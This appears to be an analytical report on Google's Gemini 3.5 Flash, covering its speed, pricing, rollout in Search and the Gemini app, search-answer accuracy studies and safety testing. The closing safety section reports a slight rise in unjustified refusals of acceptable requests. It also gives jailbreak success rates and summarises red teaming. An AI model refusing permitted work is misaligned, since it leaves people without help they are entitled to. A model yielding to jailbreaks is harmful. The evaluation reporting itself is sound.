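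Its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, needed only 1.3 minutes for the same overall score. Artificial Analysis attributes the improvement to faster output and fewer tokens. At the 304 tokens per second Artificial Analysis measured, 1.3 minutes is enough for about 24,000 tokens, so the drop in tokens seems to have helped more than the faster output.

Artificial Analysis calculates these times instead of timing the tests. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, it divides the answer and reasoning tokens per task by the model's output speed, then takes a weighted average across the benchmarks. The result excludes the time tools take to run. The order can also differ on a particular kind of work, as in Vals AI's Terminal-Bench tests, where Gemini 3.5 Flash finished slightly sooner than 3.1 Pro.

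The reasoning settings also affect the comparison. Both Claude models ran at "max" and would probably have finished sooner at a lower setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash might also have finished sooner at a lower setting, and it scored the same at "medium" as at "high" on the earlier version of the Intelligence Index.

Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so newer times are not comparable with these. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, took 0.6 minutes per task in July but 1.5 on the current index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now lists GPT-6 Luna at its "low" setting as the fastest model on that index, at 0.5 minutes.

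### How thinking levels change the wait

The day after the release, Batra measured how much each thinking level added to the wait on several small tasks. The table gives the results in seconds.

| Task | Minimal | Low | Medium | High | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic puzzle | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | – |
| Code to read a grid in a spiral | 2.0 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 11.4 | – |
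| Code to split text into listed words | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | – |
| Adding up salaries with tools | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | – | 9.3 |
| 400-word essay, total time | 3.8 | – | 9.8 | – | 28.5 |
| 400-word essay, first visible text | 1.2 | – | 5.7 | – | 14.3 |

The first five rows give the time until the answer was complete. The last row comes from a separate run in which the text appeared as the model wrote it. Every figure is from a single run, so small differences mean little. In the word-splitting task, for instance, "high" happened to use fewer reasoning tokens than "medium" and finished sooner.

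The wait at "medium" matters most because it was the default. A person who asked for the essay would have waited nearly six seconds for the text to start, then received all of it in little more than one second. Output speed doesn't measure that initial wait, which was almost all of the delay. At "minimal", the text began after 1.2 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite started after 0.6 seconds.

The extra reasoning brought no visible benefit on these simple tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the puzzle and the salary problem at every level Batra tried, and its spiral code passed all six tests each time. Its only failure was at "medium", where the word-splitting code passed four of five tests. Harder problems could justify the wait, but Batra's advice to use "minimal" for chat and "low" for agents with simple tools was sensible.

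A long prompt added little delay. Batra hid an access code in about 524,000 tokens of filler text, half the model's input limit, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it in 5.1 seconds at the "minimal" setting and 7.1 seconds at "medium". This shows that the model could read quickly. It doesn't show that the model could reliably keep track of a long conversation, because finding one distinctive sentence is much easier than the MRCR test.

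### Where the speed was useful

The fourfold advantage over GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied best to long outputs that needed little reasoning, such as drafts, web pages or large blocks of routine code. In one of Google's demonstrations, the model created several designs for an online checkout in 60 seconds. At 280 tokens per second, it could write about 17,000 tokens in that time, which would take four minutes at 70 tokens per second.

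For chat, the thinking level mattered more than the output speed. Most answers are short and people read only a few words per second, so a reply that starts promptly feels fast even if the model writes at a moderate pace. The default setting removed much of this benefit by delaying the start of replies, although Gemini 3.5 Flash still started Batra's essay much sooner than 3.1 Pro.

*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* suggests that the model's speed could make up for its extra tokens in agents that took many turns. The speed did make up for them against GPT-5.5, but by a much smaller margin than Google's claim implied. A developer already using Gemini 3.1 Pro had little reason to expect that switching would make agents finish sooner, and needed to time both models on the actual work.

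## What does it cost to use?

Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. It was cheaper per token than Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But it used so many tokens that Artificial Analysis paid 74% more to run its benchmarks on 3.5 Flash than on 3.1 Pro. Google claimed the model often cost less than half as much as other frontier models. That was true of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at their highest reasoning settings, but not of GPT-5.5 at its default setting.

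### The price per token

Google charged separately for input, cached input and output, and counted reasoning tokens as output. Cached input cost a tenth of the normal input price. It is text the service has recently processed and can reuse, such as the history an agent resends at every turn.

The table shows dollars per million tokens, according to Google, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*.

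| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.15 | 9.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | 2.00 | 0.20 | 12.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer prompts | 4.00 | 0.40 | 18.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.00 | – | 25.00 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was 25% cheaper per token than 3.1 Pro on ordinary prompts and 70% cheaper than GPT-5.5. The gap widened on very long prompts because Google charged the same rate for 3.5 Flash at any length. OpenAI doubled GPT-5.5's input price and raised its output price by half for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

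Companies split text into tokens differently, so their tokens are not quite the same unit. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 could split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6.

Google charged half the normal price for its batch service and 1.8 times the normal price for its priority service. From 1 July, Google Cloud added 10% for requests that did not use its global endpoint. After 5,000 free search queries a month, each query cost an extra 1.4 cents, as much as about 1,560 output tokens, and a single request could trigger several queries. Developers could use the model for free, within limits, if they let Google use their content to improve its products.

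### Flash prices from 2.5 to 3.8

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest output price of any Flash-tier model from 2.5 to 3.8. The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens, combined from Google's August and October 2026 price pages.

| Model | Standard input | Standard output | Discounted input and output, through 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 2.50 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 3.00 | – |
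| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 9.00 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.50 | 7.50 | 0.75 and 3.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.50 | 7.50 | 0.75 and 3.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.50 | 7.50 | 0.75 and 3.75 |

The input price rose fivefold from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, and the output price rose 3.6-fold. Google charged $1.50 per million tokens for every kind of input to 3.5 Flash. For 3 Flash, it had charged $1 for audio and $0.50 for text, so the audio price rose less steeply.

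Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash at the standard price in July, and by August it offered the introductory discount on both 3.6 and 3.7. It never extended the discount to 3.5 Flash, so in August developers using that model paid twice as much for input and 2.4 times as much for output as those using 3.7.

### From tokens to tasks

The price of a task depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Willison's pelican drawing cost just under 13 cents, almost all of it for the 14,403 output tokens. The same number of tokens would have cost about 4 cents on Gemini 3 Flash, 17 cents on 3.1 Pro and 43 cents on GPT-5.5, although each of those models would probably have written a different number of tokens.

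On a short task such as a 400-word essay, 3.5 Flash could be much cheaper than 3.1 Pro. Batra's speed measurements imply that the essay cost about 1.9 cents at the "medium" thinking level and 0.4 cents at "minimal", compared with 4 cents on 3.1 Pro, which generated more tokens at a higher price per token.

Agents reread their history at every turn, so their cost depends partly on how many turns they take. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash took an average of 49 turns per agentic task, more than any other model in the comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 took 45, GPT-5.4 took 40 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 23.

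If each turn again adds 2,000 tokens to the history, a task with *n* turns uses 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. The next table shows the cost of those tokens, excluding output.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 49 turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 2,450,000 | 552,000 |
| Input cost without caching | $3.68 | $1.10 |
| Input cost if all repeated text is cached | $0.50 | $0.19 |

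In this example, 3.5 Flash takes about twice as many turns as 3.1 Pro but reads 4.4 times as many tokens. Caching makes both models far cheaper, but 3.5 Flash still costs 2.6 times as much as 3.1 Pro, despite its lower price per token.

### What made up the $1,552 bill

In May 2026, running Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index cost $1,552 with Gemini 3.5 Flash on its "high" setting, $892 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $278 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore cost 5.6 times as much to run as Gemini 3 Flash, the model it was based on, although its price per token was only three times as high.

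Artificial Analysis attributes the rest of the increase mainly to input tokens from extra agentic turns, since output rose only from 72 million to 73 million tokens.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $278 | $1,552 |
| Output cost | $216 | $657 |
| Remainder, assumed to be input | $62 | $895 |
| Input as a share of the total | 22% | 58% |
| Input tokens if none were cached | 125 million | 596 million |
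| Input tokens if 90% were cached | 655 million | 3.1 billion |

The estimate assumes that the output counts include reasoning tokens and that the bills cover only input and output. Caching affects the estimated number of input tokens but not the dollar split between input and output. If the same share of input was cached for both models, input grew 4.8-fold. If the share was larger for 3.5 Flash, which is plausible for an agent with longer histories, input grew by more than that.

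The total rose by $1,273. Tripling the prices would have added $557 if the model had used the same number of tokens as 3 Flash. The extra input tokens added about $708 at the new prices, and the extra output tokens only $9. More than half of the increase therefore came from the model's higher token use.

Input can make up most of an agent's bill. Google's agents built an operating system for $916.92, and Google's token counts imply that about $510 of that went to new input, $340 to cached input and only $70 to output. Without the caching discount, the project would have cost almost $4,000.

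### Was it less than half the cost of its rivals?

Google wrote in its launch announcement that the model could help complete long tasks "often at less than half the cost of other frontier models". At a press briefing the day before, Pichai put the cost at between a third and a half, for about 90% of the performance, according to VentureBeat's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash can slash enterprise AI costs*.

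Those ratios roughly match the token prices, since 3.5 Flash's tokens cost 30% as much as GPT-5.5's and 30% to 36% as much as Opus 4.7's. The cost to run the index is a better measure of what whole tasks cost. Most of the costs below are from Willison's copy of the May figures. The cost for GPT-5.5 at "low" is an approximate April figure from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

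| Model and reasoning setting | Index score | Cost to run | 3.5 Flash's cost relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 57 | $5,117 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 60 | $3,357 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 55 | $1,552 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7, non-reasoning | About 51 | $1,217 | 127% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 57 | $1,199 | 129% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $892 | 174% |
| GPT-5.5, low | 51 | About $500 | About 310% |

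Google's claim holds against the two most expensive configurations, which Pichai also used in the speed chart at I/O. It fails against GPT-5.5 at "medium", which was the default setting. That configuration scored two points higher than 3.5 Flash and cost 23% less.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's default was also "medium", and it scored 55 there too. To match GPT-5.5's cost, it would have needed to cost 23% less at "medium" than at "high". That is plausible, since Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) found that moving that later model from "high" to "medium" reduced its cost per task by 29%. Even so, the two models would probably cost about the same at their default settings, not show a saving of half.

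Opus 4.7 without reasoning was cheaper than 3.5 Flash but scored about four points lower, so there was a reasonable case for paying more for Google's model. That case is harder to make against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored higher than 3.5 Flash and cost little more than half as much. However, the index combined different kinds of tasks, and a customer who needed only agentic office work might have been willing to pay more for 3.5 Flash, which easily beat 3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA.

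### The claim of $1 billion in savings

Pichai told the I/O audience that top companies processed about a trillion tokens a day. If they moved 80% of that work from other frontier models to 3.5 Flash, he said, they would save over $1 billion a year.

Eighty percent of a trillion tokens a day is 292 trillion a year, so the saving has to average $3.42 per million tokens. Compared with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash saved $3.50 per million tokens of new input, $0.35 per million of cached input and $21 per million of output. The average saving therefore depends on the mixture of these three token types. The first two mixtures in the table are hypothetical, and the third is implied by Google's figures for the operating system.

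| Kind of work | New input | Cached input | Output | Saving per million tokens | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 90% | 0% | 10% | $5.25 | $1.53 billion |
| Work with some repetition | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | $2.88 | $0.84 billion |
| The operating system project | 13% | 86.7% | 0.3% | $0.82 | $0.24 billion |

The claimed figure is sound for short requests at list prices, but much too high for long agentic projects, the use Google promoted most, because most of their tokens are cached and already cheap.

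These calculations also assume that 3.5 Flash would use as many tokens as GPT-5.5, but it used more on the Intelligence Index. Adjusting for the difference from GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" would lower the saving on short requests to about $1.2 billion, which still supports Pichai's claim. A customer who switched from GPT-5.5 at "medium" would have paid 29% more if its work resembled the index.

Very few customers used about a trillion tokens a day, as in Pichai's example. Google's model APIs handled about 27 trillion tokens a day for all developers combined. In the same speech, Pichai said that over 375 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months. For a customer just above that threshold, the equivalent saving would be about $2.7 million a year. Companies large enough to save $1 billion could also expect volume discounts, which would change the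 price gap.

The pitch was well timed. Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash, eyes token cost, performance balance* describes "sticker shock" among companies just starting to see the bills for their AI agents. VentureBeat questioned whether companies would achieve the projected savings, given their legacy systems, compliance rules and resistance to change. The number of turns was a more immediate problem because it could raise a customer's bill even if the switch went smoothly.

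### The cost per task of later models

Artificial Analysis also reports cost per task for its revised index. Like time per task, this is a weighted average across the benchmarks. The calculation uses the prices of input, cached, reasoning and answer tokens.

According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $0.59 per task and Gemini 3.6 Flash cost $0.50, with the same overall score. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost 15% less because its output was shorter and had a lower price. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* states that the newer model finished multi-step work with fewer turns and tool calls and was less likely to get stuck in loops. Google had therefore improved the behavior that made 3.5 Flash expensive, but the cost per task fell much less than the time per task, which halved.

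The drop in turns did not last. On a later version of the index, Gemini 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.58, although both had the same price per token. Gemini 3.8 Flash took more turns and wrote 30% more output tokens than 3.7, and it scored 59 compared with 56. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* advises developers who need to save tokens to lower the thinking level or use 3.7 instead.

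Both figures include the introductory discount. At the standard prices that apply from 1 January 2027, the same work would cost $0.80 on 3.7 Flash and $1.16 on 3.8 Flash. Google used a similar discount for Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model than any in the Flash tier. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists prices of $2 for input and $10 for output through 30 November 2026, and twice as much after that.

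### Did "Flash" still mean cheap?

In December 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found Gemini 3 Flash the most cost-efficient model at its level of intelligence, even though it used an unusually large number of tokens. Five months later, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run than the Pro model above it and scored two points lower. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* concluded that the Flash name no longer meant a clear cost advantage for agentic work.

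Google's competitors also raised prices. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, and Willison estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost 1.46 times as much as Opus 4.6 after accounting for its new way of counting tokens. He suggested that the three companies were testing how much their API customers would tolerate. But GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, so the cost to run the index rose by only about 20%, whereas Google's new model both cost more per token and used more tokens.

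The best argument for the price is that 3.5 Flash did work that 3 Flash could not. It scored well above the older model on the index and led by a wider margin on GDPval-AA. An extra dollar or two per task would matter little to an employer who pays a professional for hours of work, if the result needed less correction. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* adds that the speed could be worth paying for in chatbots, search, and image and video analysis.

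Developers with simpler needs could keep using cheaper models. Google still sold 3 Flash at its old price, though only as a preview, and 3.1 Flash-Lite at a sixth of the price of 3.5 Flash. The price increase therefore most affected developers who wanted a stable, moderately capable model for routine work in bulk, which had been the usual reason to choose Flash.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was fairly priced for difficult agentic work and for short requests that would otherwise have gone to a flagship model. It was poor value for the broad mixture of tasks in the Intelligence Index, where both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at "medium" scored higher and cost less. Developers could not tell from the price list which case applied to them, so they had to run a sample of real tasks and compare the bills.

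## What did it do as Google's default model?

As the default, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions in two Google products that each had around a billion monthly users. It also ran new agents that Google was adding to both. The model was free to use, but the agents went first to subscribers paying at least $100 a month. Only one of four studies of Google's AI search answers is likely to have tested this model. It found that AI Mode was reliable on simple facts but answered only about three-quarters of questions about recent news with full accuracy.

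### The launch on 19 May

Google switched the Gemini app and AI Mode to Gemini 3.5 Flash worldwide and, on the same day, released the model to developers through its API, AI Studio, Android Studio and Antigravity. Businesses got it through Gemini Enterprise and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

Some software switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash without any action by its developers. Google's API accepts the name gemini-flash-latest, an alias for the newest Flash release. Google's release notes show that the alias had pointed to Gemini 3 Flash since January and moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May.

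Programs that used the alias got a different model without changing their requests. The new model cost three times as much per token and had a lower default thinking level. Agents that operated a screen would probably have stopped working until computer use became available in June.

Google promised to email developers two weeks before changing an alias. It changed this alias on release day, so giving two weeks' notice would have meant emailing developers before it had announced the model. For most finished products, Google recommended using a specific stable model instead. That was safer, but since 8 October Google has sent requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

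### How many people used it?

Google's launch announcement said the model was available to "billions of people". At I/O, Pichai said the Gemini app had over 900 million monthly users, up from 400 million a year earlier, and AI Mode had over 1 billion. Together that is about 1.9 billion, minus the people who used both. "Billions" is a fair count of the people Google offered the model to, but a poor guide to how many used it.

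Pichai's figures count people who used the products before the release, when older models were answering. Someone who asked one question in a month could count as a user, and people in the Gemini app could choose a different model. The number of people who used Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore unknown, although it was probably very large. Daily requests in the Gemini app had grown more than sevenfold in a year while the number of users had slightly more than doubled, so the average user was making about three times as many requests.

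Pichai also said that AI Overviews, the summaries that appear automatically above ordinary search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users. That figure should not be counted in the total, because Google announced 3.5 Flash as the default only for AI Mode, which users have to open. But on the same day, Google made AI Mode easier to reach by taking people there when they typed a follow-up question under an AI Overview.

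### Answers and interactive pages in Search

AI Mode retrieves web pages, and the model uses them to write an answer with links, so answers can cover events after the model's knowledge cut-off. Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a larger search box that also accepted images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs. People in nearly 200 countries and territories could let AI Mode draw on their Gmail and Google Photos without a subscription.

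Google also planned to use the model's coding ability for what it called generative UI, in which the model writes a small interactive page to answer a single question. Someone who asked how a watch works might get a moving diagram, and one of Google's demonstrations explained gyroids, a kind of repeating curved surface. Google promised to offer this free to everyone in the summer of 2026. If the code of a simulation contained a mistake, a reader would have little chance of noticing it.

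Google planned to give US subscribers longer-lasting "mini apps" in the following months. Its example was a fitness tracker that used live maps, reviews and local weather. Google also planned to let Search find appointments and call some kinds of local businesses for US users.

### Information agents

An information agent watches a subject in the background and sends the user a written update when something changes. A person looking for an apartment could enter all their requirements once and then hear about suitable listings as they appeared. The agents searched news sites, blogs and social media posts, along with Google's live data on finance, shopping and sports.

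Users started an information agent by including a phrase such as "keep me updated on" or "alert me when" in a request to AI Mode. 9to5Google (2026) considered speed its main advantage over Google's other tools. Scheduled actions in the Gemini app ran at most once a day and Spark ran every 15 minutes, whereas an information agent could report news immediately.

Google had said that AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers would get the agents first, but Search Engine Journal reported that only Ultra subscribers had them at launch. By 12 June, Ultra subscribers could use them in every language and market where AI Mode was available, and Pro subscribers were due to get them in the summer. PPC Land pointed out that these subscribers were a small fraction of AI Mode's billion users, most of whom paid nothing.

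### Gemini Spark

Gemini Spark, a personal agent in the Gemini app, used Gemini 3.5 Flash with the Antigravity harness. It ran on Google's servers, so it kept working after the user closed their laptop. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), Spark could, for example, check monthly credit card statements for new subscription fees, collect deadlines from a school's emails, or turn scattered meeting notes into a document and draft the email to go with it.

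At the US launch, Spark could use Gmail, Google Docs and other connected apps, as well as websites the user had signed in to. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US*, it also had a remote browser that could add items to a shopping cart, and a remote computer for running code.

Users chose whether to turn Spark on and which apps to connect. Google designed it to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails". This was sensible, given how often the model failed at long professional tasks. Google's examples did not include editing a document, where a mistake could also be serious.

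| Date in 2026 | Who got Spark |
|---|---|
| Week of 19 May | Selected testers |
| 29 May | AI Ultra subscribers in the United States |
| July | AI Pro subscribers in the United States |
| From 29 July | AI Pro subscribers in Australia, over several weeks |

Jetstream's *Gemini Spark Rolls Out to All Google AI Ultra Members* (2026) gives the date in May, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) gives the Australian one. On 31 July, Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026) described Spark as available worldwide. However, Google's documentation at the time of the US Pro launch excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria, according to APH Networks' *Google's Gemini Spark Agentic AI Assistant Now Rolling Out to More Users*.

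Gemini 3.6 Flash was in the Gemini app by the end of July, so many subscribers outside the United States may never have used Spark with 3.5 Flash. Those who did were mostly Americans on the most expensive plans.

### What free and paying users received

Free users got Gemini 3.5 Flash in the Gemini app and AI Mode. Subscribers had higher usage limits in the Gemini app and extra features. For example, those in the United States got Daily Brief, a morning summary of their email and calendar.

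In the same week, Google changed how it limited use of the app. It had previously capped the number of prompts, allowing, for example, up to 30 a day with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the AI Plus plan and 100 on AI Pro. Under the new rules, each request used up part of an allowance, and the amount depended on the request's complexity, the features involved and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshed every five hours until the user reached a weekly cap. Google (2026) argued that this was fairer because a simple text question needs far less computation than a video or a complex coding request.

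The table gives each plan's allowance as a multiple of the free plan's. The last column divides the plan's price by the number of additional free-sized allowances it bought.

| Plan | Monthly price | Allowance | Price per additional allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | – |
| AI Plus | $7.99 | 2 | $7.99 |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 | $6.66 |
| AI Ultra | $100 | 20 | $5.26 |
| AI Ultra, higher tier | $200 | 80 | $2.53 |

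Many subscribers disliked the new usage limits, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini's new usage limits are live, and users already seem frustrated* (2026). Some complained that AI Pro gave them less usage per dollar than AI Plus. That is true of the total allowance, but the total includes usage that everyone got free. Pro cost slightly less than Plus per unit of usage beyond the free amount.

A stronger complaint was that people couldn't tell how much usage they had bought. Google's help page lists allowances as multiples of the standard allowance but doesn't give the size of the standard allowance. Users also reported that one prompt to Gemini 3.5 Flash could use a few percent of a five-hour allowance. At 3% per prompt, the allowance would cover 33 prompts, and the weekly cap could stop the user sooner.

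A user who reached the cap on one of Google's biggest models moved to a smaller one. Google also planned to sell Pro and Ultra subscribers extra credits for the Gemini app. The new limits did not apply to users under 18, and Google announced them only for the Gemini app, not for AI Mode.

### Why a default's errors matter

Most people who use a default model have not compared it with alternatives, and a small error rate can affect many of them. Search Engine Land suggested that Google might be giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than 5 trillion searches a year and a test in which 9% of AI Overviews were wrong.

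That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an AI answer. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found an overview on only 13.7% of the popular searches they tried. Correcting for this lowers the estimate from about 51 million wrong answers an hour to 7 million. The lower figure is still rough because the 9% error rate comes from test questions rather than ordinary searches, and it describes an older model.

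People may also be less likely to discover the mistakes, since a reader who doesn't open the sources is unlikely to find out that one of them contradicts the answer. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

The model's 61% hallucination rate was measured without search, so it is not an estimate of how often AI Mode was wrong. Studies of Google's search products are more relevant, but most tested other models.

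### Did any study test this model in Search?

The 9% error rate comes from Oumi, an AI company that tested 4,326 searches on behalf of the *New York Times*. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) gives an accuracy of 85% with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google objected that the benchmark contained wrong answers and that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another. The Decoder added that the study did not show whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

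Two studies came after the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Google Search* is an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to health questions.

| Study | Dates of testing | Product | Did it test Gemini 3.5 Flash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | October 2025 and February 2026 | AI Overviews | No |
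| Xu and colleagues | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | AI Overviews | No |
| Common Sense Media | 19 May to 1 July 2026 | AI Mode and AI Overviews | Probably, in AI Mode |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16 to 18 September 2026 | AI Overviews | Unknown |

Common Sense Media's testers used accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. They ran more than 2,600 searches and prompts during the first six weeks after 3.5 Flash became AI Mode's default.

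| Result | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on simple facts, such as who holds an office | 90–100% | 85–90% |
| Fully accurate on news a few days old | About 75% | About 75% |
| Rejected a question's false premise | About 80% | About 50% |
| Offered a hotline or medical referral when one was needed | 77% | 58% |

Errors about the news usually involved details. During a disease outbreak, both products identified the disease correctly but gave case counts that did not match official figures. Both also gave a final outcome for a federal case against TikTok that was still in court. Such errors are hard to spot because the rest of the answer is accurate.

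The testers also repeated questions about history word for word, and 43% of the repeat answers differed in accuracy, depth or perspective. Of more than 2,100 citations across both products, 29% led to sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube. Only 30% of the sources were high-quality ones, such as government agencies, universities or peer-reviewed research.

Google told Axios that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and that it could not reproduce the findings (*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026). The first objection may apply to some of the mental health prompts, but not to plain questions about current facts. The second objection is weak, because a product that gives different answers to the same question will often fail to repeat a particular mistake. Common Sense Media has a possible conflict of interest because it receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI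 Foundation, but it says funders have no part in its testing.

These results describe AI Mode as a whole. A wrong answer could come from the model, from the pages the search system retrieved or from Google's safety filters. AI Mode could also use the earlier conversation, so its advantage over AI Overviews may not come from the model. In one test, AI Mode connected a red mark on a user's knuckles with their previous searches about extreme weight loss and urged them to get emergency care, while AI Overviews suggested eczema.

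### Health answers and their sources

Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google and got an AI Overview for 96% of them. They identify the model only as Gemini, and Google had released three newer Flash models by then, so 3.5 Flash may not have produced these answers. The results do show that Google's AI answers were still poorly sourced in September.

An automated checker compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it. After correcting for the checker's errors, the researchers estimated that the sources supported 57% of these statements (range 45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited included that advice.

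The answers were better than their citations. An AI grader using criteria written by physicians found no errors in 93% of the overviews it checked for factual accuracy. In emergencies, 95% of the overviews recommended care with the right urgency. But where physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the overviews made one. Well-sourced overviews were not more likely to be accurate, so readers could not judge an answer's quality by its citations.

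In the spring, Xu and colleagues had found a much lower rate, with 11% of claims unsupported. They asked simpler questions, used a different checker, and judged single claims, while Agnoli and colleagues judged longer statements. If a statement contains four claims, each with an independent 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all four are supported is 63%. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their headline numbers suggest.

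### The effect on publishers

Publishers lose money when an AI answer replaces a visit to their site. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half the pages that AI Overviews cited, while Google's own advertisements still appeared beside the overviews. They cite a mid-2025 survey of publishers in which the median site's traffic from Google Search had fallen 10% in a year. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic.

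All of this happened before Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the model did not cause it, but the changes in May could make the problem worse. Follow-up questions now kept people in AI Mode, and information agents read news sites and blogs for users. Google promised that people would still get a range of results and that links would become more relevant as a conversation continued. More relevant links would help publishers only if people clicked on them, and Google gave no figures for clicks from AI Mode.

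## How was its safety assessed?

Google found Gemini 3.5 Flash somewhat safer than Gemini 3 Flash in tests for harmful content, but it published only the differences between the two models, not how often either failed. For the most severe risks, such as help with building weapons, Google relied mainly on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran extra tests only for cyberattacks. Google was probably right that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach a dangerous level, but it published little evidence for this and even less for its claim of stronger safeguards.

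### Automated tests against Gemini 3 Flash

In these tests, software judged the model's responses. Google DeepMind reported each result as a change from Gemini 3 Flash, in percentage points.

| Test | Change | Better direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.9 | Lower | Improved |
| Multilingual safety | −2.6 | Lower | Improved |
| Safety of text responses to images | 0 | Lower | Unchanged |
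| Tone of refusals | +8.9 | Higher | Improved |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8 | Lower | Slightly worse |

The model card explains what a plus or minus sign means only for tone. The meanings of the other signs come from the next model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which labels the same five tests. A minus sign on the safety tests means fewer violations. The plus sign for unjustified refusals means 3.5 Flash refused slightly more acceptable requests than 3 Flash did.

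This last result appears to contradict the launch announcement, which said the model was less likely to refuse safe requests. Google made that claim while discussing its cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) safeguards, so it may have meant only requests about those subjects. It gave no figures for such requests.

A change in the rate of unsafe responses is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A drop of 3.9 percentage points would eliminate 78% of violations if Gemini 3 Flash broke Google's rules in 5% of its text responses, but only about 10% if it broke them in 40%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports absolute rates. Across the systems in that study, 11.08% of responses were unsafe under ordinary conditions and 18.65% under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

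Google's figures imply a minimum failure rate for one test. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 5.45 points lower than 3.5 Flash on multilingual safety. If the score is the percentage of responses that broke the rules, 3.5 Flash failed at least 5.45% of the time on that version of the test, or about once in 18 responses. Such tests usually use prompts chosen to cause trouble, so the rate in everyday use was presumably much lower. Google also reviewed flagged responses by hand and concluded that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

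Google revises these tests from one model card to the next, so readers cannot add up the changes to follow safety across several generations.

### Human red teaming

Google had specialist teams from outside the group that developed the model red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Google DeepMind reports that 3.5 Flash met its child-safety thresholds for launch and did as well as or better than Gemini 3 Flash on its content policies overall. The teams also looked for problems that those policies did not cover, compared the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found "no egregious concerns".

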